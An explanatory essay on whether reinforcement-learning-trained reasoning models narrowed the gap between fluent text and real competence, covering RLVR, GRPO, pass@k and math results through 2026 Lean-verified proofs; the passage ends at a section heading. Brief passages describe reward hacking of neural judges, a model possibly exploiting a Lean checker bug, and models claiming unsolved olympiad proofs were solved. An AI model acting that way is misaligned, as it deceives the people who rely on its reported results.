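# Did reasoning-trained AI models close the gap between sounding competent and being competent?

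## What do fluency and competence mean, and how far apart were they in 2024?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants built on such models reached a mass public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and for about two years they wrote well on many subjects that they could not reliably get right. In late 2024 developers began to release reasoning-trained models, which write out a long working before they answer. Developers train them to do this by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever led to a successful attempt. These models went on to solve olympiad problems and finish software tasks lasting hours. Whether they also closed the gap between sounding competent and being competent depends a good deal on the kind of competence and on how wide the gap was to begin with.

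### How a chat model learns to write well

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a string of letters common enough in text to have its own entry in the model's vocabulary. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model of 2024, has about 200,000 tokens, according to *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez et al., 2025). The word "measurement" is one token, while "strawberry" is three, "str", "raw" and "berry". Asked for the capital of Spain, the model predicts "The", adds it to the text so far, predicts "capital", and continues until the sentence is complete.

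Developers first pretrain the model on a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The model predicts a hidden token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues point out in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) that this objective rewards a plausible continuation without checking whether the resulting claim is true. A pretrained model will continue any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions, so developers then tune it for chat. They train it on example dialogues and then, in a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback, on people's judgements of which answers are better. Those judgements favour correct answers only as far as the person judging can tell a correct answer from a convincing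 one.

### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and her or his co-authors' best-known contribution is a pair of terms.

Formal linguistic competence covers the capacities needed to produce and understand a given language, such as knowing that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, or that "the keys to the old kitchen cabinet" takes "are" rather than "is". Functional linguistic competence covers the abilities that people need to get things done with language but that are not specific to language. Mahowald and colleagues name four: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, situation modelling (keeping track of who and what is where through a story) and social reasoning.

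The division between fluency and competence comes from neuroscience. Brain scans show that certain areas of the frontal and temporal lobes respond when people listen to, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. People with global aphasia, which strokes can cause, lose nearly all their language, yet some can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and handle complicated social situations. Patients with semantic dementia show the reverse pattern, continuing to speak while losing knowledge such as the usual colour of a pumpkin.

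This evidence shows that language and thought can be separate in the human brain, but not that they divide the same way in a neural network. The group also proposes that capable models will need separate machinery for each, which it describes as speculation. The distinction does not depend on that proposal. *Large Language Models* (2023), an essay on what it means to say that such models understand, treats the two competences as worth separating whether or not one accepts the basis in neuroscience.

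In a version of their paper dated April 2024, Mahowald and colleagues reported that the formal competence of language models in English was close to human level. On BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, a model trained on roughly as much language as a child hears scored 86%, against 89% for people. Functional competence was uneven. GPT-4 multiplied small numbers correctly but did badly with large ones. Models produced sequences such as "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." They could use the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly and still fail to conclude, when told that the syntax had improved, that the semantics had too. Models gained formal competence from pretraining alone, and it levelled off at a high level, whereas functional competence grew less steadily with scale and often needed special tuning or an outside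 tool such as a calculator. The group thought functional competence was possible for models trained on text, since text contains so much of what people know. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), a follow-up on the inner workings of models, still found a clear gap between the two.

Conversational fluency is the ability to produce well-formed, relevant and plausible text on almost any subject. It includes slightly more than formal competence, because even a plausible paragraph about kidney disease requires some knowledge of kidneys. Competence means getting the task itself right, whatever the answer sounds like. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing models that act through software tools, gives the example of an agent that ends a conversation by saying it has booked a flight. The outcome, however, is whether a reservation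 exists in the database.

### Why fluent text misleads people

Listeners judge how well a person thinks by how well they speak, and they are usually right, because what people say depends on what they know, want and have worked out. Mahowald and colleagues argue that this habit misleads people about machines, and did so long before modern models. People credited Eliza, a very simple chat program of the 1960s, with intelligence.

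People also generalise from one ability to another. Someone who can do multivariable calculus can nearly always do single-variable calculus, because they learned it first. A model may not have acquired its abilities in that order. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses this example. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model does at least as well on every question. But a user who sees its successes may trust it with all of mathematics, and so get more wrong answers than a user who knows the first model's limits and gives it only arithmetic.

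To measure the habit, they asked survey respondents how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements over 79 kinds of task. Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, but the revisions people did make followed patterns that a program could predict. When the researchers applied these patterns to real models, they found that larger models matched people's expectations better where mistakes did little harm. The trend reversed where mistakes did serious harm, and short interactions made people overconfident about the largest models. For this last step, the researchers predicted people's choices rather than observing people at work with GPT-4, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the harm.

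### Ceiling, floor and breadth

A language model's competence can mean its ceiling, its floor or its breadth. The ceiling is the hardest tasks it can solve at least sometimes, the floor is the easy tasks it gets right every time, and breadth is the range of kinds of task it handles. For a cook, these would be the hardest dish she has ever made successfully, the simple dishes she always gets right, and how far she can stray from her usual menu. Diners who have eaten a cook's hardest dish assume she can make the simple ones reliably, and with cooks that assumption is generally right.

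Because a model's output varies from run to run, testers need to state how many attempts they allow. The measure pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k the chance that at least one of k attempts does, and pass^k the chance that all k do. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- pass^k = pᵏ

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Its chance of succeeding on all three of three attempts (pass^3) is about 42%, while its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@3) is about 98%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, and it gives some indication of the ceiling. An airline's customers each get one attempt, and the airline needs all of them to succeed, so pass^k on easy tasks is the natural measure of the floor.

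Two other terms are needed to interpret scores. A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer, such as the steps of a calculation. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its inputs, tools and memory and carries out its actions. A score always reflects both the model and its harness, and the harness can make a large difference. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) notes that GPT-4's score on one set of programming problems ranged from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with a better one.

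### What chat models could do in 2024

Programming gives a good first measure of the most that models could do in 2024. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published that August, consists of 500 real bugs and feature requests from open-source Python projects. Given the description and the code, the model has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. GPT-4o solved 33.2% with the best of several harnesses, up from 16% on the original SWE-bench, whose tests often rejected valid solutions. Developers who reviewed the 500 problems estimated that only 45 would take more than an hour, so most of GPT-4o's failures were on tasks judged to take an hour or less. If anything, the score overstates GPT-4o's ability, because models trained on internet text had probably seen some of this public code before, as OpenAI acknowledged.

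Chat models were further from competence on longer tasks. The research organisation METR (2026) later re-estimated the 50% time horizon of older models, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 6.9, and five or six minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, depending on the harness. The two models' intervals overlap, so there was little detectable improvement on this measure in more than a year.

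In mathematics the contrast with fluent knowledge was starker. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives GPT-4o 88% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. On the AIME, a 15-question contest for strong American high-school students, the same model solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average, fewer than two questions per paper. (A table in the same post puts its single-attempt score at 9.3%.)

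The most telling figures for the floor come from customer service. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) had models handle returns, exchanges and bookings for a simulated customer under a written company policy, and scored each conversation by the final state of the database. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on one attempt and about 35% of the airline tasks. When success meant completing the same retail task eight times out of eight, the rate fell below 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the rate would have been only about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have handled some requests almost every time and a larger group erratically or hopelessly, and a customer could not tell from the tone of the conversation which kind of request theirs was. In one failure, the customer wanted to exchange two items. The policy allowed one exchange per order, with all items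 listed together, but the agent exchanged one item immediately and so could not exchange the other.

Letter counting became the most famous failure of the period. Most models answered two when asked how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", according to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024). Conde and colleagues had GPT-4o count the r's in 7,790 English words, and it got 15.25% of them wrong. In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2024) asked it to count a random letter in each of 500 words, and it was right 82.4% of the time. They give its score on MMLU as 85.0%, so it was about as accurate on a task suited to a seven-year-old as on university-level exam questions. Both teams drew their words from general lists that include many rare ones, so the error rate on everyday vocabulary may have been lower.

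The usual explanation for letter-counting errors is tokenization, since a model that receives "str", "raw" and "berry" never sees the individual letters. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) supports this, reporting that GPT-4 miscounted letters in short words even when it wrote out its steps. Xu and Ma disagree. They gave several models the words as separate letters and saw no general improvement, but GPT-4o got every counting task right when they had it reason before answering. The two results concern different models and do not establish why the error arises. But they make it hard to maintain that GPT-4o lacked the ability altogether, because it could spell the word and count the letters but often did neither when asked for an immediate answer. Some of the gap in 2024 was therefore between what a model could do when it wrote out its working and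 what it did by default.

### What would count as narrowing the gap

Fluency had little room left to rise by 2024, so the gap could narrow only if competence rose. A model would show that the upper limit of competence had risen if it succeeded, at least sometimes, on tasks that GPT-4o could not do at all, such as harder contest problems or jobs that take a skilled person hours instead of minutes. That model could still fail at easy tasks, such as counting the letters in "strawberry".

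To meet the floor for competence, an agent would have to get easy tasks right every time, so a high average is not enough. An agent that succeeds on 99% of attempts has a 92% chance of getting through eight in a row, but only a 37% chance of getting through a hundred.

Breadth is the hardest of the three to define, because nobody has a complete list of the kinds of task. Gains would have to reach work that developers did not specifically train for, including work with pictures, unfamiliar rules or other people. In practice, the gap will have narrowed by this measure when a person who has watched a model do one thing well can safely trust it with the next. Vafa and colleagues studied this inference from one task to another.

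## How does reinforcement learning turn a chat model into a reasoning model?

In Xu and Ma's tests, GPT-4o counted letters perfectly, but only when they had it reason before answering. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model to write out its reasoning by default and improves that reasoning. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program checks each final answer and gives it a score, the verifiable reward, which is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the reasoning that ended in correct answers more likely.

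### The training loop

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published an unusually full account of this training. It released two models in January 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1, and a peer-reviewed paper followed in *Nature* that September. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started R1-Zero from a pretrained model that had had no chat tuning at all. One round of its training went like this:

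1. The training program takes a question with a known answer and puts it into a template that asks for the reasoning first and the answer after it.
2. The model writes 16 separate responses. They differ because the program picks each token partly at random.
3. Another program scores every response. For a maths problem it compares the final answer with the known one, and for a coding problem it runs the code against a set of tests. A response also earns a reward of equal weight for keeping its reasoning and its answer in the places the template marks out.
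4. The training program adjusts the model's parameters so that the better responses become more probable and the worse ones less.

Each update used 512 responses to 32 questions, and the run lasted 10,400 updates, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. Nobody graded the reasoning, so a response with a faulty step and a correct final answer earned as much reward as a flawless one. Guo and colleagues did not use a second neural network to judge the steps because they had seen models exploit such judges during long training runs. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task.

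### How GRPO scores an attempt

Step 4 needs a standard for judging responses. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that most developers had used for chat tuning, a second network called a value model predicts how much reward a response will earn, and the program compares the actual reward with that prediction. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives two reasons to avoid using a value model. It is usually about as large as the model in training, and predicting the reward is especially hard when the workings are long, because the model in training may later contradict what it wrote at the start.

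*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and compares each response with the others to the same question. The comparison produces a number called the advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of the two correct responses and lowers that of the other six, each in proportion to its advantage. If only one of the eight had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a correct response is reinforced more strongly when correct responses are rarer.

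GRPO also limits how much each update changes the model. It compares a response's probability under the updated model with its probability under the version that generated it. Once the ratio has moved a set distance in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the training objective. A separate penalty grows as the model diverges from a reference copy.

If all eight responses are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are wrong. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call these zero-advantage groups and show that they contribute nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. They are common on problems the model rarely solves. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, a group of 16 has an 85% chance of containing no correct response,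 compared with about 3% if the model solves it on 20% of attempts. GRPO therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time and whose answers a program can check. Developers usually run it with many more samples per question than PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), because a response's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group.

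### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced the first prominent reasoning-trained model, o1, on 12 September 2024. It attributed the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought but did not publish the algorithm. The training helped most on tasks where a program can check the answer. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME 2024 contest with one attempt each, while GPT-4o solved 12%. In simulated programming contests, o1 ranked in the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o in the 11th. On MMLU, where GPT-4o already scored 88%, o1 reached 90.8%. OpenAI's human raters strongly preferred an early version, o1-preview, to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and maths, but not for some writing and language tasks.

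R1-Zero shows more clearly what the training contributes, because DeepSeek measured the same model throughout. Its average pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer, reaching hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem, though the reward did not depend on length. Guo and colleagues report that the model increasingly checked its results and tried other approaches when one failed, and that at one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. In one response, after squaring both sides of an equation twice, it broke off, called this an "aha moment", and went back to the beginning. Some of the growth came from a change of settings after 8,200 updates, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens and both length and accuracy jumped.

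This training included no examples of checking, but R1-Zero's pretraining text very probably did. Guo and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and so a significant amount of written-out reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model could already generate plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning strengthened the good ones.

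R1-Zero was also poor at conversation. It mixed English and Chinese within a single response and was hard to read. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's replies with a rival's, it won 24.7% of comparisons. It was much better at solving contest problems than at talking about them, almost the opposite of the chat models of 2024. To make a usable assistant, DeepSeek started again from the pretrained model. It fine-tuned this model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it again on a mixture of reasoning and ordinary tasks, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. After the first fine-tuning, the model's AIME score was 59.0%, lower than R1-Zero's, but it recovered in the later stages. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 79.8% on the AIME and won 87.6% of the AlpacaEval comparisons.

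### More computation per question

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses when answering a question rather than during training. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so it does more when it writes out longer reasoning. It can also record intermediate results in that reasoning and read them back. R1 uses few tokens on easy problems and many on hard ones, though Guo and colleagues still found it overthinking simple questions.

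OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy on the AIME against computation and found a steady rise, both with more training and with more time spent on each question. The computation axis is logarithmic in both plots, so each gain of the same size took several times as much computation as the one before.

Another way to use extra computation is to have the model attempt a problem several times and take the most common final answer. This method, called majority voting, works even for models not trained in long reasoning. According to slides from a Stanford (2026) course on reinforcement learning, it raised the score of Minerva, an earlier Google model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of competition problems, though the gains stopped well before 100 samples. On the AIME, it raised R1-Zero from 77.9% to 86.7% with 16 samples per problem, and o1 from 74% to 83% with 64. When OpenAI instead drew 1,000 samples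 from o1 and chose among them with a learned scoring function, the score was 93%.

Voting helps when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one, even if most attempts fail. If the model makes the same mistake most of the time, voting selects that mistake. This is probably why voting helped o1 so little on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Voting over 64 samples raised its overall score from 77.3% to 78.0% and slightly lowered its score in biology.

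A reliable way to check a model's answers improves results more than taking a vote among them. OpenAI gave a version of o1 extra programming training and tested it on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With the 50 submissions per problem that human contestants get, the model scored 213 points, about the median. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. The model could write correct programs but could not pick them out from the incorrect ones.

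### New ability, or old ability made dependable?

R1-Zero's improvement on the AIME is a rise in pass@1, which could mean that the model became able to find solutions it could not find before, or that it went from finding them occasionally to finding them nearly every time. Comparing pass@k before and after training can help distinguish the two, because a model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts will probably fail with one attempt but will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256.

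Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, testing openly available models on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The RLVR-trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the original models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter model without the training solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than the trained version did. When the team trained a model themselves, its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while its pass@256 fell.

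Training can raise a model's average success rate while making it less likely to ever solve some problems. Suppose a model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Its average pass@1 is 6%, and with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. Training then raises A to 90% and lowers B to 0.1%. Average pass@1 is now 45%, but the chance of solving B at least once in 256 attempts has dropped to about 23%. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in one model's results on Minerva. After training, more problems had a success rate near 100%, but more also had a rate of zero.

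Some correct numerical answers in 256 attempts could be lucky guesses, so the group read the workings behind rare successes. The untrained model solved 25 of the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and had at least one valid working for 24 of them. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where guessing cannot pass a set of tests. The group also found that the untrained model assigned high probability to the trained model's workings, but they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that RLVR as then practised sharpens abilities the pretrained model already has, whereas distillation, which is training on a stronger model's workings, adds new ones. They left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result.

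Most of the replies address the question Yue and colleagues left open. ProRL (2025) uses longer training, and Cai and colleagues count longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning among the methods that other researchers have found to expand what a model can solve. Results from longer training cannot overturn what Yue and colleagues measured in shorter runs.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what the fall means. If a model gets a problem right once in eight samples, its success rate is probably around 1/8, so its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 and only concentrates probability on the workings the model already favours, and rarer workings on other problems may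 be lost. In their run with a 7-billion-parameter model, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They then looked at the problems that the original model had failed 256 times out of 256. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of problems went the other way, so the total fell. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight samples, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. (Under GRPO such groups would teach nothing. Chen and colleagues gave wrong answers a reward of −1 without subtracting the group mean, so the model still learned to avoid them.)

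This shows that a falling total can hide real gains. It is weaker evidence that training creates ability from nothing, because a model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time. Some of the improvements are also small. On pass@256, the final recommended method only equals the original model on one of four benchmarks and beats it by 0.4 points or less on two others. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it gains ten points, but that is only three of the contest's 30 problems.

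Cai and colleagues got a larger effect by giving the model some help. They drew 256 samples per problem to find the ones at or just past the model's limit, wrote teacher-guided solutions for about 20 of them, fine-tuned the model on these, and then ran ordinary GRPO. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points higher than before training, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by half a point. Because a teacher guided the solutions, the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone, but it suggests that reinforcement learning can build on a very small amount of outside help.

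Studies of how models combine skills have found broadly similar results. *Select and Improve* (2026) gave models chains of small algebra problems. When the fine-tuning examples included chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. When they included none, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. The researchers note that this is in tension with an earlier finding that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The trained models solved games with more numbers than they had trained on, using arrangements of steps that were not in the training data, though some arrangements remained fragile. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training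 on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on linked triples from 40% to 69%. Accuracy here is averaged over single attempts, so the gain could reflect a new ability or more reliable use of an existing one.

That distinction may matter less than it first appears. No language model gives exactly zero probability to any piece of text, so "cannot solve" means "did not solve within so many attempts". On long problems, ability consists of getting each step right reliably. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) bases its explanation on the fact that the chance of a fully correct chain shrinks exponentially with its length. If the steps are independent, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a 50-step problem about once in 70,000 attempts, while a model that gets each step right 97% of the time will succeed on more than one attempt in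 five. Training that raises per-step accuracy this much makes a practically unsolvable problem solvable without adding any new kind of step.

Yue and colleagues are probably right that most of the gain from ordinary RLVR comes from making existing solutions dependable, but their result probably isn't a fixed upper limit. Their experiments, and those of Chen and Cai, used models with at most 32 billion parameters, while R1's base model has 671 billion, and it is unclear how far the results carry over to the largest models. For someone who gets one answer to one question, a rise from 2% to 90% in the chance of a correct answer is in practice a new ability. People who sample many answers in search of a correct one can be worse off. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts are most useful on problems a model solves only occasionally, and ordinary training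 can leave the model unable to solve those problems.

### Tools and rubrics

DeepSeek-R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. Guo and colleagues expected this to be easy to fix, because the training loop hardly has to change. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The training program then samples several whole runs instead of several workings, and scores each by its final result. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies GRPO this way to mathematics with tool calls, using one rule-based score for the entire run, and *DeepDiver* (2025) applies it to searching the open web. For software, the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, which rewards a model for how closely its code change matches the one human programmers made. The model trained with SWE-RL solved 41.0% of the problems in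 SWE-bench Verified.

Longer tasks make the method less efficient. Every action in a successful run gets the same credit, including any mistakes the agent later recovered from. Checking the result also takes longer. Because each evaluation was slow, DeepSeek had done little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering by the time of R1, and R1 improved little on its predecessor at those tasks.

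Many tasks have no answer for a program to match. For these, developers can write a rubric, a list of things a good response should contain, and have another model score the response against it. The score serves as the reward in the same loop. A rubric is more specific than a general request to pick the better answer, but the score still depends on a model's judgement, and that model, like the human raters of earlier chat models, can reward an answer for being convincing. Training on a model's judgement can also lead to reward hacking. For R1's general helpfulness, DeepSeek used a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. It used this reward only for the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final stage, because longer training with it led to reward hacking.

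## How far did mathematical competence rise?

DeepSeek's training program checked only final answers, and the AIME, where every answer is a whole number, is marked the same way. A high AIME score does not establish that a model can write a proof, and in early 2025 the models mostly could not. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov et al., 2025) had human experts mark leading reasoning models' solutions to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for full proofs. Most of the models earned less than 5% of the marks, including some that did well on contests with numerical answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's newest model, earned about a quarter. The models generally claimed to have solved the problems anyway, so readers could not use their tone to find the errors.

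### From olympiad proofs to research problems

Four months later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world contest for school students. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose within the contestants' time limit of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. Each scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. IMO coordinators marked Google DeepMind's solutions. OpenAI chose three former medallists to mark its solutions, though it also published the proofs.

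Neither system solved the sixth problem. Contestants had to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 by 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square bare in every row and every column, and prove that no arrangement takes fewer. The best arrangement takes 2,112 tiles, while the more obvious one, which leaves the diagonal bare, takes 4,048.

FrontierMath, a test from the research institute Epoch AI, goes well beyond school mathematics. Its hardest level, Tier 4, has research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the technology outlet QbitAI (2026) in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

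The two scores come from different versions of the test. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in the tier. Some of the early failures may have been correct answers that Epoch marked wrong. But even if 42% of Tier 4 problems had errors, and Epoch had marked a correct answer from the 2025 model wrong on every one of them, the model's score would still have been under 50%.

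Epoch knew the answers to the Tier 4 problems, whereas the FrontierMath Erdős set consists of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, about 3%, within a fixed limit on computation. Those solutions show a higher peak ability than any contest could, but the model rarely reached it within that limit.

### How Lean checks a proof

An open problem has no answer key, so somebody has to check the proof itself. Mathematicians normally do this by reading it, and they let authors skip steps that an expert can fill in. A fluent author can unknowingly hide an error in one of those skipped steps.

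*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A person or a model writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and the argument. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already checked. If any step does not follow, the kernel rejects the proof, however convincing the accompanying explanation may be.

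Lean lets authors leave gaps while they work. They can write the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or declare new axioms, including the theorem they are trying to prove. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements of famous problems, therefore accepts only proofs that contain no "sorry" and use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

Translating a known proof into Lean is hard, and models have become very good at it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, reports in *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, that he was formalising Fermat's Last Theorem when an internal Anthropic model finished first. The model followed a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's argument, so the achievement was in translation and detail rather than discovery. The formalisation completed a list of 100 theorems that people had been working through for 20 years.

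Lean itself can have bugs. Days later, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that a bug in Lean, since fixed, let a tiny bogus proof of the same theorem pass. Such bugs matter more when a model writes the code, because a model under pressure to get a proof accepted may exploit one instead of proving the theorem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard argues that AI-written Lean code is real evidence, but only after some further tests.

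### The Riemann hypothesis

The most thorough use of those tests so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the inputs at which the zeta function equals zero, except a well-understood family, lie on one particular line. If it is true, the number of primes below a given number strays as little as possible from the best-known estimate.

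A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it on four grounds:

1. The formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and no other. Volunteers put the Mathlib statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem.
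4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

The fourth test largely protects against bugs in the checkers, since a fault in one is unlikely to recur in another. Two of the checkers also have a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. The volunteers ran all the checkers on an export that could not run code, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

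This is very strong evidence that the theorem is true, but weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone. James Maynard of Oxford put his confidence in the theorem at 98 or 99%, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, after which Claude "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. He released a four-page note with the code, but not the written argument, which runs to more than 250,000 pages.

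### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's best-known result involved much less human mathematics, though people still directed the effort. It concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether a fluid in three dimensions that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which is called a blowup. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, and accepts a proof of any one of four statements. In statements A and B the flow stays smooth, and in C and D it can break down, possibly with a smooth outside force acting on the fluid.

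OpenAI announced a proof of statements C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026. In the solution, a fluid that begins at rest forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit, while the fluid's total energy stays finite. The proof uses an outside force, so it left open whether such a blowup can happen without one.

The system was a large group of agents running on an internal model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The effort went as follows:

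- OpenAI's staff launched groups of agents on every open Millennium problem, with some groups trying to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth and others that they break down.
- About 100 agents settled a related question in some 50 hours, showing that a blowup can occur in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.
- The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They also collected useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others.
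- A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

Work on Navier–Stokes alone used about 130 billion tokens, equal to about two million responses at the maximum length DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero. The result is hard to compare with the two solved Erdős problems because both the model and the budget were different. The announcement included no solutions to the other Millennium problems.

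There is some dispute about how independent OpenAI's work was. The company began it after hearing rumours that it later traced to Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who were working on related equations. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts the pair kept in Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI denies this, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that an internal investigation found his prompts could not have influenced the system. No outside body appears to have confirmed that finding. The two teams did prove different results about the Euler equations, since Buckmaster and Alpöge's needed an outside force and OpenAI's did not.

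### When the code and the paper disagree

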